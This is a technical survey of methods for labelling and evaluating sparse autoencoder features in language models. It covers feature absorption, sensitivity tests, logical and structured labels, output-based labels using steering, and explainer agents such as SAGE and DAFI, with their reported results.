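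$$\frac{\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

and keep the S feature silent. The "short" feature then needs an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, and the penalty is about $1.41\lambda$. Both versions reconstruct the vector perfectly, but the second saves $0.59\lambda$ every time the word appears. In an autoencoder that keeps only the $K$ largest activations, it uses one place instead of two.

As a result, "words beginning with S" is too broad a label for the general feature. "The word 'short'" correctly describes when the other feature fires, but omits that the feature also carries information about the first letter. In an online discussion of *A is for Absorption*, Joseph Bloom, one of the researchers, mentions a feature for "assistance" that also fires weakly on "help". It had absorbed first-letter information for both "a" and "h", which a label about assistance would not convey.

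The "sta" feature that an expert found with Kim and colleagues' system seems to be a similar case. An accurate label would be "words beginning with 'sta', except 'state'". The exception reflects how the autoencoder divided up the words, and not necessarily how the subject model treats "state". In a dictionary of another size, the feature might include "state", or might also exclude "station" and "start". Listing every exception would soon make labels unreadable, so it may be better to keep the general label and record which other features cover the exceptions.

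The same calculation explains why an autoencoder may combine two independent properties. Suppose every input has one of ten colours and one of ten shapes. A dictionary can represent them with 20 features, two active at a time, or with 100 features such as "red square", one active at a time. If the dictionary is large enough, sparsity favours the 100. Every label can then be correct, but "red" is divided among ten features. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well, so the activations alone don't show whether the subject model represents "red square" as one feature or two.

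There is some evidence that real dictionaries contain such combinations. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Leask and colleagues found that they could often approximate a feature as a mixture of a small number of more basic units from a smaller set. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) try to prevent the problem in training. In *Tree SAE*, they train an autoencoder to learn broad features together with the narrower ones beneath them, to reduce absorption and splitting. Such a hierarchy would also give an explainer a natural group of features to label together.

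### Sensitivity: how often a feature fires when it should

Absorption tests need a list of concepts with known answers. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, developed a test that needs neither such a list nor a label. It measures a feature's sensitivity, which is how often the feature activates on texts similar to its activating examples.

For each feature, the researchers collected 15 activating examples, including the ten strongest, and cut each to the active token and the ten tokens on either side. GPT-4.1 mini then wrote ten new texts of the same kind. If the feature fires on eight of them, its sensitivity is 0.8. In early trials, the researchers also gave GPT-4.1 mini an automatic label for the feature, but this made the new texts less likely to activate it. They believe the labels were sometimes too general.

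They applied the test to a Gemma 2 2B dictionary with about a million features. Of 10,000 features sampled at random, 2,061 were suitable. The rest activated too rarely or often did not activate on shortened versions of their own examples. Most of the suitable features did well. But of the 1,347 that had an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. The labels of these 82 features were good enough for a scorer to separate activating passages from random ones, but the features did not activate on at least half of the similar texts that GPT-4.1 mini wrote.

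Such gaps matter when someone uses a feature as a detector. Tian and colleagues give the example of a feature for harmful requests. If its sensitivity is low, a request that doesn't activate it may still be harmful, and studying the feature reveals only how the subject model handles some harmful requests.

#### The blinded check

A low score could also mean that GPT-4.1 mini had written bad texts. To check this, people compared 102 texts with examples of high-scoring features, without knowing where each text came from. The set contained 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature, 24 real activating examples and 16 texts written for other features. Raters marked each text as "indistinguishable", "closely related", "weakly related" or "unrelated".

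The raters found 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the real ones. They called only one of the 62 failed texts unrelated. They also rated all 16 texts for other features as weakly related or unrelated, so they were not accepting everything. The comparison is rough because there were only 24 real examples, and the true rate for these could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 93%. At least one of the paper's authors did some of the rating, though the blinding limits how much this could have affected the result.

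Most of the texts looked right to the raters, but the check does not explain why the feature did not fire on them. The cause may be absorption, or the feature may require a condition that neither the raters nor GPT-4.1 mini noticed, such as a particular grammatical construction. Absorption would mean that the feature misses some examples of its concept, while an unnoticed condition would mean that the apparent concept was too broad. Editing a failed text one element at a time, or checking which other features fire on it, could help to distinguish these explanations.

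The test also leaves out many of the hardest features to label. Tian and colleagues kept only features that still fired on at least 90% of their shortened examples. This excludes features whose second condition usually lies more than ten tokens away, such as one that fires on a particular word only if the document began as a contract. They acknowledge that the filter may favour simpler features.

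#### Wider dictionaries

Average sensitivity falls as dictionaries grow. In 29 Gemma Scope dictionaries for the same layer, it was between 0.92 and 0.94 with about 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million, so the share of similar texts on which a feature fails to fire roughly doubled, from about 7% to 14%. The decline in sensitivity remained after the researchers accounted for how often features fire. Among dictionaries of the same size, those with more active features per token had higher sensitivity.

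Both trends match what Chanin and colleagues found for absorption, so absorption may explain part of the decline. Filtering complicates the comparison, because it removed 51% of the features at the smaller width and 79% at the larger. But the researchers saw the same decline in smaller dictionaries of seven designs, including Matryoshka autoencoders, which are meant to work better as width increases. A larger dictionary can therefore have features with narrower, clearer meanings and still cover each meaning less completely.

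### Labels as logical formulas

Researchers began writing labels with explicit "and", "or" and "not" before language models wrote them. In 2020, Mu and Andreas described the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of an image classifier by combining 1,105 concepts that people had already marked in a set of pictures, such as "water" and "blue". They treated a neuron as active wherever its value was in the top 0.5%, then measured how well its active regions matched the regions that fit a formula:

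$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|N \cap L|}{|N \cup L|}$$

Here $N$ is the set of places where the neuron is active and $L$ is the set of places that fit the formula. The score, called intersection over union, is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the sets don't overlap.

Omitting a condition from a label lowers its IoU sharply if researchers compute IoU on a natural sample. Suppose a feature activates only on "return" in its legal sense, and a million passages include 1,000 with a non-legal "return" and 100 with a legal one. The label "return" fits 1,100 passages, of which 100 activate the feature, so its IoU is 100/1,100, or 0.09. The correct label scores 1. Detection would usually give both labels a perfect score if tested on activating and random passages. But to compute IoU, researchers must know whether each concept is present in every input, which is why Mu and Andreas needed annotated pictures.

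There are too many possible formulas to try them all, so their program built them step by step. It started from the best single concepts, extended them with another concept using "and", "or" or "not", and kept the ten best formulas at each step. Raising the maximum length from one concept to ten increased the average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099. Some increase was to be expected, because a longer formula can always match the same data at least as well as a shorter one. Even with ten concepts, most of the neurons' activity remained unexplained.

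The single concept that best matched one neuron was "bullring", with an IoU of only 0.05. A formula of ten concepts, which included baseball, tennis, volleyball and other playing areas but excluded football fields and railings, raised the IoU to 0.17. Mu and Andreas concluded that the neuron detects sports fields in general, except football fields, which someone who saw only the label "bullring" would not have understood.

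They also inspected 128 neurons by hand. For 88 of them, the formula described something meaningful, while the other 40 fired on at least some unrelated concepts. Ten of the 88 formulas had the form "A and not C". In 28, the concepts looked unrelated but shared a visual pattern. For example, the neuron with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" turned out to detect vertical rails, which the annotations had no term for. An "or" in a formula can therefore reflect a gap in the vocabulary rather than separate triggers.

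Mu and Andreas left spatial relations such as "above" and "below" for later work. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) lists later studies that added relative position and hierarchy. It also points out that a search can miss the best formula if it keeps only a few candidates at each step, and presents a search that is guaranteed to find it. Even the best formula can use only annotated concepts.

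### Structured labels written by language models

Boggust and colleagues have a language model fill in a template instead of using a fixed list of concepts. Their labels, called semantic regexes, have three basic parts. A *symbol* is an exact string, so the symbol "color" matches only "color". A *lexeme* covers the forms of a word, such as "colors" and "coloring". A *field* covers a category of meaning, so the field "color" matches "red" and "blue". The model can put these parts in sequence, offer alternatives, make a part optional or restrict the whole pattern to a context. The label for a politician's last name after a title is `[:field political title:][:field last name:]`.

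This format can express "A in context B", "A or B" and a fixed order of words. It has no operator for "except", so a label for the "sta" feature would have to state the exception in ordinary language within one of its parts. It also can't directly express who did what to whom when the word order varies.

GPT-4o mini wrote and scored labels in this format and in ordinary prose for 100 features per layer in three dictionaries. The structured labels were about as accurate overall, although statistical tests confirmed this only for some combinations of score and dictionary. They were also shorter, with a median of 41 characters compared with 139 for prose labels written from a Delphi-style prompt. When the researchers repeated the labelling with different examples of the same feature, the structured labels were identical 33.6% of the time, while the Delphi-style labels never were. This consistency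 makes it easier to notice when two features have the same label.

The format also lets researchers count the parts in each label. Across 1,000 features per layer, labels for later layers had more parts and used more fields, sequences and alternatives. This suggests that compositional features are more common deeper in the model. However, GPT-4o mini wrote the labels, and it may also write a long label when it cannot find a clear pattern. For one highly polysemantic feature, it produced an incoherent list of words and symbols in a "syntax" context.

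Boggust and colleagues then tested whether the labels help people find a feature's boundary. They gave 24 AI experts labels for 12 features of GPT-2 Small and asked for three phrases that would activate each feature and one near miss that would not. The score was the highest activation on the three phrases minus the activation on the near miss. People did at least as well with structured labels on nine of the 12 features. The researchers had chosen features with accurate labels in both formats, so the test measured how well people understand accurate labels, not how often explainers write them.

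The errors show how a label's wording affects what people think makes a feature fire. One feature fires on "expected to" and its variants. Its prose label added that the phrase often indicates anticipation or prediction, so one participant offered "He does not know meaning of the phrase expected to" as a near miss, but the sentence activated the feature strongly. Another feature fires on times followed by "p.m." One participant given the prose label wrote an evening time without "p.m.", while everyone given the structured label included it.

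Short labels also misled people. The structured label for a feature about days of the week led many participants to write a single word, such as "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. The prose label mentioned specific events and prompted longer phrases that activated the feature more strongly. Similarly, someone who reads the field "musician" might expect "guitarist" to activate the feature, but it responds to famous musicians such as Taylor Swift.

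Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi argue that existing labels are too broad and don't allow for a feature having several meanings. Their labels consist of separate components, and their explainer refines them over several rounds by searching a tree of explanations. They report that both the structured format and the tree search improved the labels, and that testing with close negatives exposed biases in existing methods. Separate components also suit near-miss testing, because a researcher can remove one component at a time and check whether the feature still fires.

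## Labels that describe what a feature makes the model say

Some features activate on pieces of text that look unrelated but are likely to be followed by similar words. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model output words associated with reputation. It fires where such words are likely to follow. Invented examples might be "the scandal damaged the firm's" and "a school with an excellent", which have no topic in common and don't contain the word "reputation". The feature's detection score was 0.6, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

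Paulo and colleagues call this an output feature, one that causes an easily described property of the model's output. An explainer working from the feature's inputs would have to work out where the subject model is likely to predict a word about reputation, which means reproducing part of that model's computation. Working from its outputs is easier because the explainer only has to identify that the promoted words are about reputation.

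A feature with a simple input pattern can also have an effect that its label doesn't describe. If the full-stop neuron imagined by Bills and colleagues prepares for a capital letter, it should make capitalised words more likely, but if it counts sentences, it might not affect the next word at all. Huang and colleagues, using a causal test, and Parkhamchuk and Payne, checking by hand, both found that labels written from activating text are often a poor guide to such effects.

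### Reading the promoted tokens

A language model chooses its next token by comparing its final activation vector with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. Each comparison gives a score, called a logit, and the model converts the logits into probabilities. An active feature adds its decoder direction $\mathbf{d}$ to the residual stream, so researchers can compare that direction with the token vectors without running the model:

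$$\mathbf{w} = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{d})$$

The rows of $W_U$ are the token vectors, and LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies just before the comparison. Suppose $\mathbf{d} = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the vectors for "reputation", "image" and "cheese" are $(1, 1)$, $(0.5, 1)$ and $(-1, 0.2)$. Without the rescaling, the scores are 1.4, 1.1 and −0.44, so the feature promotes the first two words and suppresses the third.

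Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues call this method VocabProj in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025). They give an explainer the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens and ask for a description. They estimate that, for all the feed-forward neurons of Gemma 2 2B, VocabProj takes about 1/140 of the computation needed to collect activating examples from 25,000 short passages. Since May 2025, Neuronpedia has used both kinds of evidence, in a version of OpenAI's prompt that lists the most promoted tokens as well as activating examples.

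The method leaves out everything that later layers do with the feature, and it works worst in early layers. It also can't describe an effect that has no matching words, such as one that depends on a token's position. It can also mislabel features that suppress words. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* describes a neuron that lowers the probability of any whole number between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not distinguish between promoted and suppressed concepts, so their method could label such a neuron just "years", even though it makes years less likely.

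### Steering and the intervention score

The other way to gather output evidence is to steer the feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues do this with a method called TokenChange. They run 32 short random passages through the model with and without the feature held at a high value, then give the explainer the tokens whose logits changed most on average. Unlike VocabProj, TokenChange includes the effects of later layers.

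Paulo and colleagues go further and score the label against text that the steered model writes. For each feature, they took 40 passages that activate it and cut each one off at the first token on which it fires. They used ten of these to find the tokens whose probability rose most under steering, and Llama 3.1 8B wrote a short label from those tokens. From each of the other 30, the subject model wrote up to eight tokens with steering and up to eight without. A scorer then read each text and computed how probable the label was as the ending of "The above passage contains an amplified amount of". The intervention score is

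$$S = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{i \sim G_I(x)}\big[\log p(z \mid i)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{g \sim G(x)}\big[\log p(z \mid g)\big]\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $z$ is the label, $G_I(x)$ is the set of texts the model might write with steering, and $G(x)$ is the set it might write without. The score is the average increase in the label's log-probability when the scorer reads steered text instead of ordinary text. If the probability of "reputation" rises from 0.1% to 2%, that prompt contributes $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$. The comparison matters because the reputation feature fires where words about reputation are already likely, so its label would fit some of the text without steering.

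#### Why the strength must be fixed

Strong enough steering can make any direction look meaningful. Suppose a random direction raises the logit of "teapot" by 0.1 more than that of any other token for each unit of strength, and "teapot" starts with a probability of 1 in 100,000. At strength 10, its odds against all other tokens rise by a factor of at least $e^{1} \approx 2.7$, too little to notice. At strength 200, the factor is at least $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million, and the model writes almost nothing but "teapot". The label "teapots" would then get an excellent score, even though the direction has no role in the model.

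Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only at equal strength. They measure strength by how far steering shifts the model's next-token probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\sigma = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_t p(t \mid x)\,\ln\frac{p(t \mid x)}{p_I(t \mid x)}\right]$$

where $p$ and $p_I$ are the probabilities of token $t$ without and with steering. If a model is undecided between two tokens and steering changes the probabilities from 50/50 to 80/20, the divergence is about 0.22. A change to 90/10 gives 0.51. For each feature, the researchers adjusted the steering until the average divergence was within 10% of a target.

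Features of the trained autoencoder scored higher than random directions at the same intervention strength, and the effects of random directions remained uninterpretable even in late layers. Shuffling the labels among the features also lowered the scores. A high intervention score is therefore evidence for a label, as long as the scores being compared come from interventions of equal strength.

#### The relation to fuzzing scores

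Paulo and colleagues then compared two labels for each feature in layer 32. One came from text that activates the feature and had a fuzzing score, and the other came from steering and had an intervention score. The two scores were slightly negatively correlated, so features that were harder to describe from their inputs tended to be a little easier to describe from their outputs.

The trend is too weak to show how many poorly labelled features are output features. It also varied by layer. Nearly all intervention scores were low in early layers, and the last layer showed little correlation for reasons that remain unclear. But many features with low fuzzing scores had effects that a short label could describe. At least some features seemed impossible to label only because researchers had looked at the text that activates them and not at their effects, so a low score on activating text is not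 enough to call a feature incoherent.

### Combining evidence from both sides

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether output evidence improves labels, using about 9,600 SAE features and 2,560 neurons from four models. GPT-4o mini wrote most of the labels, and the researchers ran two tests on each one.

For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five unrelated ones. The label passed if average activation was higher on the first five, so it failed if the feature did not activate on any of the ten. For the output test, the model continued three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", at four steering strengths. GPT-4o mini then received the label and three sets of 12 texts, one set from steering the feature and two from steering random features, and had to pick the set that matched the label. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

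The table gives the percentage of labels that passed. The last two columns give the results for a single label written from all three kinds of evidence and for the three separate labels joined together.

| Dictionary | Test | Activating text | VocabProj | TokenChange | One label from all three | Three labels joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, residual stream | Input | 56.6 | 50.1 | 44.7 | 66.6 | 57.7 |
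| Gemma 2 2B, residual stream | Output | 49.2 | 56.5 | 54.9 | 64.9 | 66.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, feed-forward | Input | 50.4 | 20.9 | 22.3 | 55.7 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, feed-forward | Output | 35.1 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, residual stream | Input | 30.3 | 18.2 | 21.4 | 36.0 | 28.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, residual stream | Output | 71.8 | 64.2 | 72.0 | 71.2 | 75.4 |

For Gemma, each kind of evidence did better than the other on its own test, and labels written from all the evidence beat every individual method on both tests. The Llama results don't support the paper's claim that output evidence does best on the output test for all models and feature types. On that test, Llama labels written from activating text did better than those from VocabProj and about as well as those from TokenChange. The text that activates a feature may often be about the same subject as the words it promotes,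 in which case either kind of evidence gives a usable label.

The output test is also fairly easy, because a label only has to fit its own feature's effects better than it fits those of two random features. A vague label with the right topic could pass, as it could in a detection test against random text. The researchers checked the judge against three graduate students on 100 features, and the results supported using a language model for this task.

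Input and output labels that had passed both tests were read in pairs for 100 Gemma features. The labels were similar for 41 features and had no clear relation for 13. For another 23, the promoted tokens pointed to a broader concept than the activating text did. One of these had an input label about bird species and wildlife and an output label about birdwatching.

In the remaining 23, the two labels described different parts of what the feature does. A blog post by the same researchers, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, explains one case. The feature fires on words such as "Election", "Inauguration" and "funeral", and promotes "day", "week" and "year". Its input label mentions political events and its output label mentions units of time. Together they suggest that the feature helps complete phrases like "election year" and "inauguration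 day". Identifying this kind of compositional feature takes both sets of evidence, because the condition is in the input and the consequence is in the output.

Output evidence can also provide labels for features with no activating examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 Gemma features that Neuronpedia listed as never active and tried to activate them with text based on the tokens each feature promotes and suppresses. They activated 62% of the residual-stream features and 9% of the feed-forward ones. Of these successes, 73% came from a prompt with only a start-of-text marker and one token, and 12% came from sentences written to fit the labels. A feature that responds to an isolated token may still never fire on ordinary text, so most of these successes are weak evidence about whether the labels are right.

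### Label scores and success at steering

People who want to control a model often choose features by their labels. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* tests whether autoencoders with better label scores are also better for steering. The researchers trained 90 autoencoders on three models and compared each one's SAEBench interpretability score with its steering score. A language model assigned the steering scores by judging whether the steered text expressed the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. Kendall's rank correlation between the two scores was 0.30, so the autoencoder with the higher interpretability score also steered better in about 65% of pairs.

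The researchers then kept only features that strongly changed the model's confidence in its next token. This raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 for Gemma 2 2B, on a scale from 0 to 2. The improvement was almost uncorrelated with label scores (−0.07). The paper concludes that interpretability is irrelevant or even harmful for the best steering features. But the improvement is measured as a percentage of each dictionary's original score, so it also depends on how badly the dictionary steered before. The result shows only that label scores don't predict how much selection helps.

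### Features that are simple from neither side

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use only the model's weights to find which tokens a feature promotes and which tokens activate it. They compare its decoder direction with the output token vectors to find the promoted tokens, as VocabProj does, and its encoder direction with the input token vectors to find the activating tokens.

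A feature passes on either side if its top tokens have similar spellings, are close together in the model's vector space, and score clearly higher than the rest. On the output side, an average of 24% of features passed in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B. The features that passed in the 9B model include one for "freezer", "ice" and "chilled" and another for forms of "trust". These shares depend heavily on the thresholds. For the 9B model, looser thresholds gave 50% and stricter ones 10%, though the pattern across layers changed little. The spelling criterion may also exclude some clear output features, since words like "day", "week" and "year" share few letters.

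To test whether these features affect what the model writes, Liu and Deng switched each one off on the text that activated it most strongly. The logit of the feature's top token changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. A change of 0.8 alters the token's odds against an unaffected token by a factor of 2.2. Switching off a failing feature with a direction of similar length changed the same logit by at most 0.13. That comparison favours the passing features, because the token was chosen to suit them. But switching off the passing features also changed the model's overall next-token probabilities much more, which the choice of token can't explain.

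In Llama 3.1 8B, this approach rarely works in the early and middle layers. In early layers, many features respond to recognisable input tokens, but almost none promote a clear set of output tokens. In the last layer, more than half promote such a set. Around layer 11 of 32, fewer than 1% pass either the input test or the output test. These middle-layer features may still represent something that people can describe, because the input test only finds features that respond directly to particular tokens. A feature that combines information from earlier layers would fail both tests even if it tracked a clear abstract property.

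Some of these features may affect where the model gets information from instead of which word it writes next. In an attention layer, the model computes a query at each token's position and compares it with a key from each earlier position, which determines where it reads from. Liu and Deng found features that strongly shape the queries or keys of the next layer. In each test, switching off a feature that shapes queries changed the relevant attention at least 43 times as much, at the median, as switching off a comparison feature. For features that shape keys, the ratio was between 9 and 37.

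A neuron that counts sentences could work this way, by helping the model find the right earlier sentence when it processes later tokens, without promoting any word itself. An accurate label would have to describe what the feature makes the model look for, or which positions it makes the model read from. An explainer can't get that information from activating examples or promoted tokens.

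## Explainers that run experiments or read the feature directly

A one-pass explainer has only the excerpts it is given. If they show "return" only in legal text, it can't check whether the word activates the feature elsewhere. Some newer methods address this by letting the explainer write its own test texts and measure the feature's activation on them. Others use no examples and instead train a model to describe the feature's direction in words.

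### MAIA, the forerunner in vision models

The experimental approach developed in work on image models. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) presented MAIA, an agent that labels neurons by writing and running short programs. It often starts with the 15 images that activate a neuron most. It then generates new images or edits existing ones, for instance to compare a bow tie on a pet with one on a child, and measures the activation again.

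The researchers also tested MAIA on 85 artificial neurons, having chosen what would activate each one. Some responded to one concept, some to "A or B" (trains or instruments), and some to A only in the presence of B (a dog, but only with a leash). Hired judges compared pairs of labels with the true condition. They preferred MAIA's label to an older one-pass method's 73% of the time, and to a human expert's 53% of the time. This is rare evidence on compositional conditions with known answers, but the percentages pool all three kinds of neuron, and the concepts were simple.

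For real neurons, the researchers pooled the image descriptions written for every method's labels and tested each label on the whole pool. Suppose a neuron fires on trains or dogs, and one method labels it "trains" while another method's label mentions dogs. The pool will then include descriptions of dogs, and the incomplete label "trains" can score lower because dogs count as neutral under it.

Rott Shaham and colleagues warn that MAIA still needs supervision, because it tends to look for confirmation and to draw conclusions from a few images. MAIA is also expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports that using it to label 100 neurons cost about \$65 for one image model and \$116 for another.

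### SAGE, step by step

Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, applied the idea to sparse autoencoder features in language models. GPT-5 plays every role in their system, which works as follows:

1. The explainer reads the ten excerpts that activate the feature most and writes four competing hypotheses. At least one should concern text that will *not* activate the feature.
2. For each hypothesis, the system writes a short text that should activate the feature if the hypothesis is right.
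3. The subject model reads the text, and the system records the feature's activation.
4. An analyser compares the result with the prediction. It can accept the hypothesis, reject it, refine it, or keep it and try a different text to find out why the prediction failed.
5. Once every hypothesis has been accepted or rejected, or the turns have run out, a reviewer looks for gaps and can ask for more tests, up to three times.
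6. The system combines the accepted hypotheses into one description. If they describe unrelated patterns, the description lists each of them.

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's one-pass method, using GPT-5 as the explainer for both. They took ten random features from each of four layers in three models. In the generative test, a language model wrote sentences from the label alone, and a sentence passed if the feature's activation on it was more than half the feature's maximum in the ten starting excerpts. The predictive test was a form of simulation on held-out excerpts with high, medium and low activation. The table shows averages over the four layers.

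| Subject model | Sentences that passed, one-pass | Sentences that passed, SAGE | Predictive correlation, one-pass | Predictive correlation, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 31% | 64% | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 4B | 17% | 40% | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 42% | 72% | 0.67 | 0.74 |

The success rate nearly doubled overall, from 30% to 59%, while the correlation rose only from 0.64 to 0.71. One would expect this if SAGE mainly narrows broad labels, which can do well in simulation but often fail the generative test.

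In one of the paper's examples, the one-pass label for a Qwen feature was English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", measured no activation, and narrowed the label to "can't". In another, the one-pass label for a Gemma feature mentioned multithreading and locks. SAGE found that the feature fires on locks in Python, C++ and Java code but not on "He turned the lock on the door." SAGE wrote the door sentence itself as a near miss, and testing it showed that the feature's condition has the form "A in context B".

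There is less evidence that SAGE helps with abstract features. Most of the labels shown in the paper replace a general description with a more exact word pattern. A feature labelled as land-based habitats and animals turns out to respond to the word "terrestrial", and another responds to "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong" but not to "Amsterdam". These usefully correct labels that sound more abstract than the feature. But SAGE is also better equipped to find word patterns than situations. Its instructions direct the explainer to the tokens with the highest activations and call for the reviewer's extra test sentences to be three to ten words long. A feature for contradicting something said a paragraph earlier would probably not activate on any of those sentences.

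The success rate improved in late layers, where researchers expect more abstract features. In layer 23, it rose from 16% to 50%, averaged across the three models. But that average covers only 30 features, and late-layer features can also be output features.

The generative test, like other tests on text written from the label, never penalises a label for being too narrow. Delphi's label "The phrase 'so far'" could get a perfect score on it despite omitting "to date". MAIA's pooled test would be more likely to catch the omission, because another method's label might lead to a sentence with "to date".

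### SAGE's labels against near misses

*From Input to Output*, which presents an agent called DAFI, retested SAGE on 100 Gemma 2 2B features. For each label, a language model wrote texts that should activate the feature and similar texts that should not. The similar texts follow the close negatives of Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi. With SAGE's labels, 84.6% of the texts that should activate the feature did, and 72.8% of the similar texts correctly did not. With DAFI's labels, the figures were 91.6% and 91.2%.

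DAFI's first drafts, before any refinement, scored 83.8% and 80.4% on what appear to be the same features. SAGE's labels were therefore no better on this measure after rounds of testing than DAFI's unrefined drafts. Part of the reason may be that DAFI's instructions call for explicit exclusions, such as "adding, but not words for extra or supplementary". Specifying what a label excludes makes it easier to write a fair near miss.

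DAFI improved labels most where they were weakest. Across 250 features, correct rejection of near misses rose from 93.6% to 96.0% in the model's first layer, where features mostly track parts of words and punctuation. Near the end of the model, it rose from 73.6% to 94.0%. This is the best available sign that experiments help label harder features, not just easy ones.

The size of the improvement is uncertain, however, because DAFI revises its labels using the same scores that *From Input to Output* reports. When a label fails, the agent can also rebuild the test texts. DAFI used 2.9 rounds per feature on average. If a label had a 40% chance of passing on each fresh set of texts, it would have a $1 - 0.6^3 \approx 78\%$ chance of passing at least once in three attempts, even if it never improved. Testing the final labels on texts the agent never received would show how much of the gain is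 real.

One of DAFI's tools works particularly well for compositional features. It puts every token in the model's vocabulary into a short template and records which ones activate the feature. For one feature, none of the 255,994 tokens activated it right after the start-of-text marker. When the agent inserted "Despite" before each token, 39 of them did, including "soundness", "flawless" and "reassurance". The feature seems to respond to a good quality that follows "Despite", which neither part alone would have revealed.

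The same tool also produced a label that scored well but was incomplete. In Neuronpedia's 45 examples for another feature, the feature activates mostly on the English word "the". Probing single tokens turned up forms such as "Nella" and "Nel", and the agent's most specific hypothesis was Italian articles joined to prepositions. That hypothesis got a perfect score on both kinds of text, although it leaves out "the". The test uses only texts derived from the label, so it can't detect this omission.

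### Why the agents' results conflict

Results for other agents are less favourable. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had a model write one label in a single pass and then up to four refined versions. They ranked all the labels on seven measures, including detection, fuzzing and embedding similarity. A refined version ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

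In these comparisons, four refined labels were ranked against the original. If all five were equally good and placed in random order, a refined label would come first 80% of the time. GPT-4o mini's win rate was lower than that and Gemini's matched it. Claude's comes from only 60 features, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 72% to 91%. The rate expected by chance would be below 80% if the refined labels were near copies of one another or the process stopped early. Even so, the win rates don't establish that a typical refined label is better than the original.

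Individual cases are more persuasive. For example, one feature's first label described expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting. The refined labels added the condition that the text is in informal French.

The table compares the experiments.

| Study | Explainer | Features | Texts in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, generative test | GPT-5 | 120 | Written to fit the label | 59% passed, against 30% for one-pass labels |
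| Han and colleagues, predictive test | GPT-5 | 120 | Held-out excerpts at three activation levels | Correlation of 0.71, against 0.64 |
| Parkhamchuk and Payne | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27 | Activating and non-activating passages | Average score of 81.6%, against 83.8% |
| Marin-Llobet and Ferrando | Three models | 60 to 1,600 per model | 12 that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls per label | A refined label ranked first for 64% to 83% |
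| From Input to Output | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 250 | Texts that fit the label and near misses | 93.3%, against 83.3% for its own first drafts |

Much of the conflict comes from differences between the tests. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent only matched one-pass labels, but removing a false generalisation from a label does little to raise its score in detection and fuzzing on random text, whereas it does raise the score in the generative test. Their agent also ran on a small model, while SAGE used GPT-5 throughout, which could explain some of the remaining conflict. Nobody has yet run SAGE and a one-pass method on the same features with every kind of test.

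Most of these studies sampled features at random, so a higher average doesn't show which features benefited. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* (Maher, Schrader and Ayonrinde, 2026) instead studied features that are hard to interpret. Its agents predicted activations 7.7% more accurately than existing methods did. They also explained some features that had seemed opaque to the researchers, including one that fires on tokens representing parallels between concepts. This is direct evidence about an abstract feature, but one example doesn't show how often the method succeeds. The 7.7% gain is also in prediction accuracy, and a broad label can score well on prediction if the test has few close negatives.

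This testing uses far more computation than writing a label in one pass. *From Input to Output* measured about 0.8 million tokens per feature for both SAGE and DAFI, compared with about 4,800 for the single-pass method TokenChange. Labelling a dictionary of 16,384 features with SAGE or DAFI would therefore take about 13 billion tokens.

### SAEVerbalizer

The second family of methods avoids this drawback by not reading examples. *SAEVerbalizer*, published in August 2026, adds a feature's decoder direction to a language model's activations and trains the model to describe what was added.

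The prompt is the same for every feature. It tells the model to expect an intervention in its internal state and ends with "The target concept is:". At one layer, a program changes the activation vector $\mathbf{h}$ at each of the prompt's last four tokens to

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + 0.2\,\bar{n}\,\frac{\mathbf{d}}{\|\mathbf{d}\|}$$

where $\mathbf{d}$ is the decoder direction and $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the activation vectors at those four positions. The added vector is therefore always a fifth as long as the average activation. The later layers process the result, and the model writes a label of at most 15 tokens. Only those later layers and the parts of the model that produce its output change during training.

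#### Training data

The model learns from existing Neuronpedia labels, up to 48,000 for each dictionary. The researchers had checked 200 features by hand and found few accurate labels, so they filtered the training labels with another language model, Qwen3 30B. It read up to 12 of each feature's strongest excerpts and scored the consistency of the excerpts, the specificity of the label and how many excerpts the label fitted. A feature qualified for training if it scored at least 4 out of 5 for both consistency and specificity and its label fitted at least 87.5% of the excerpts.

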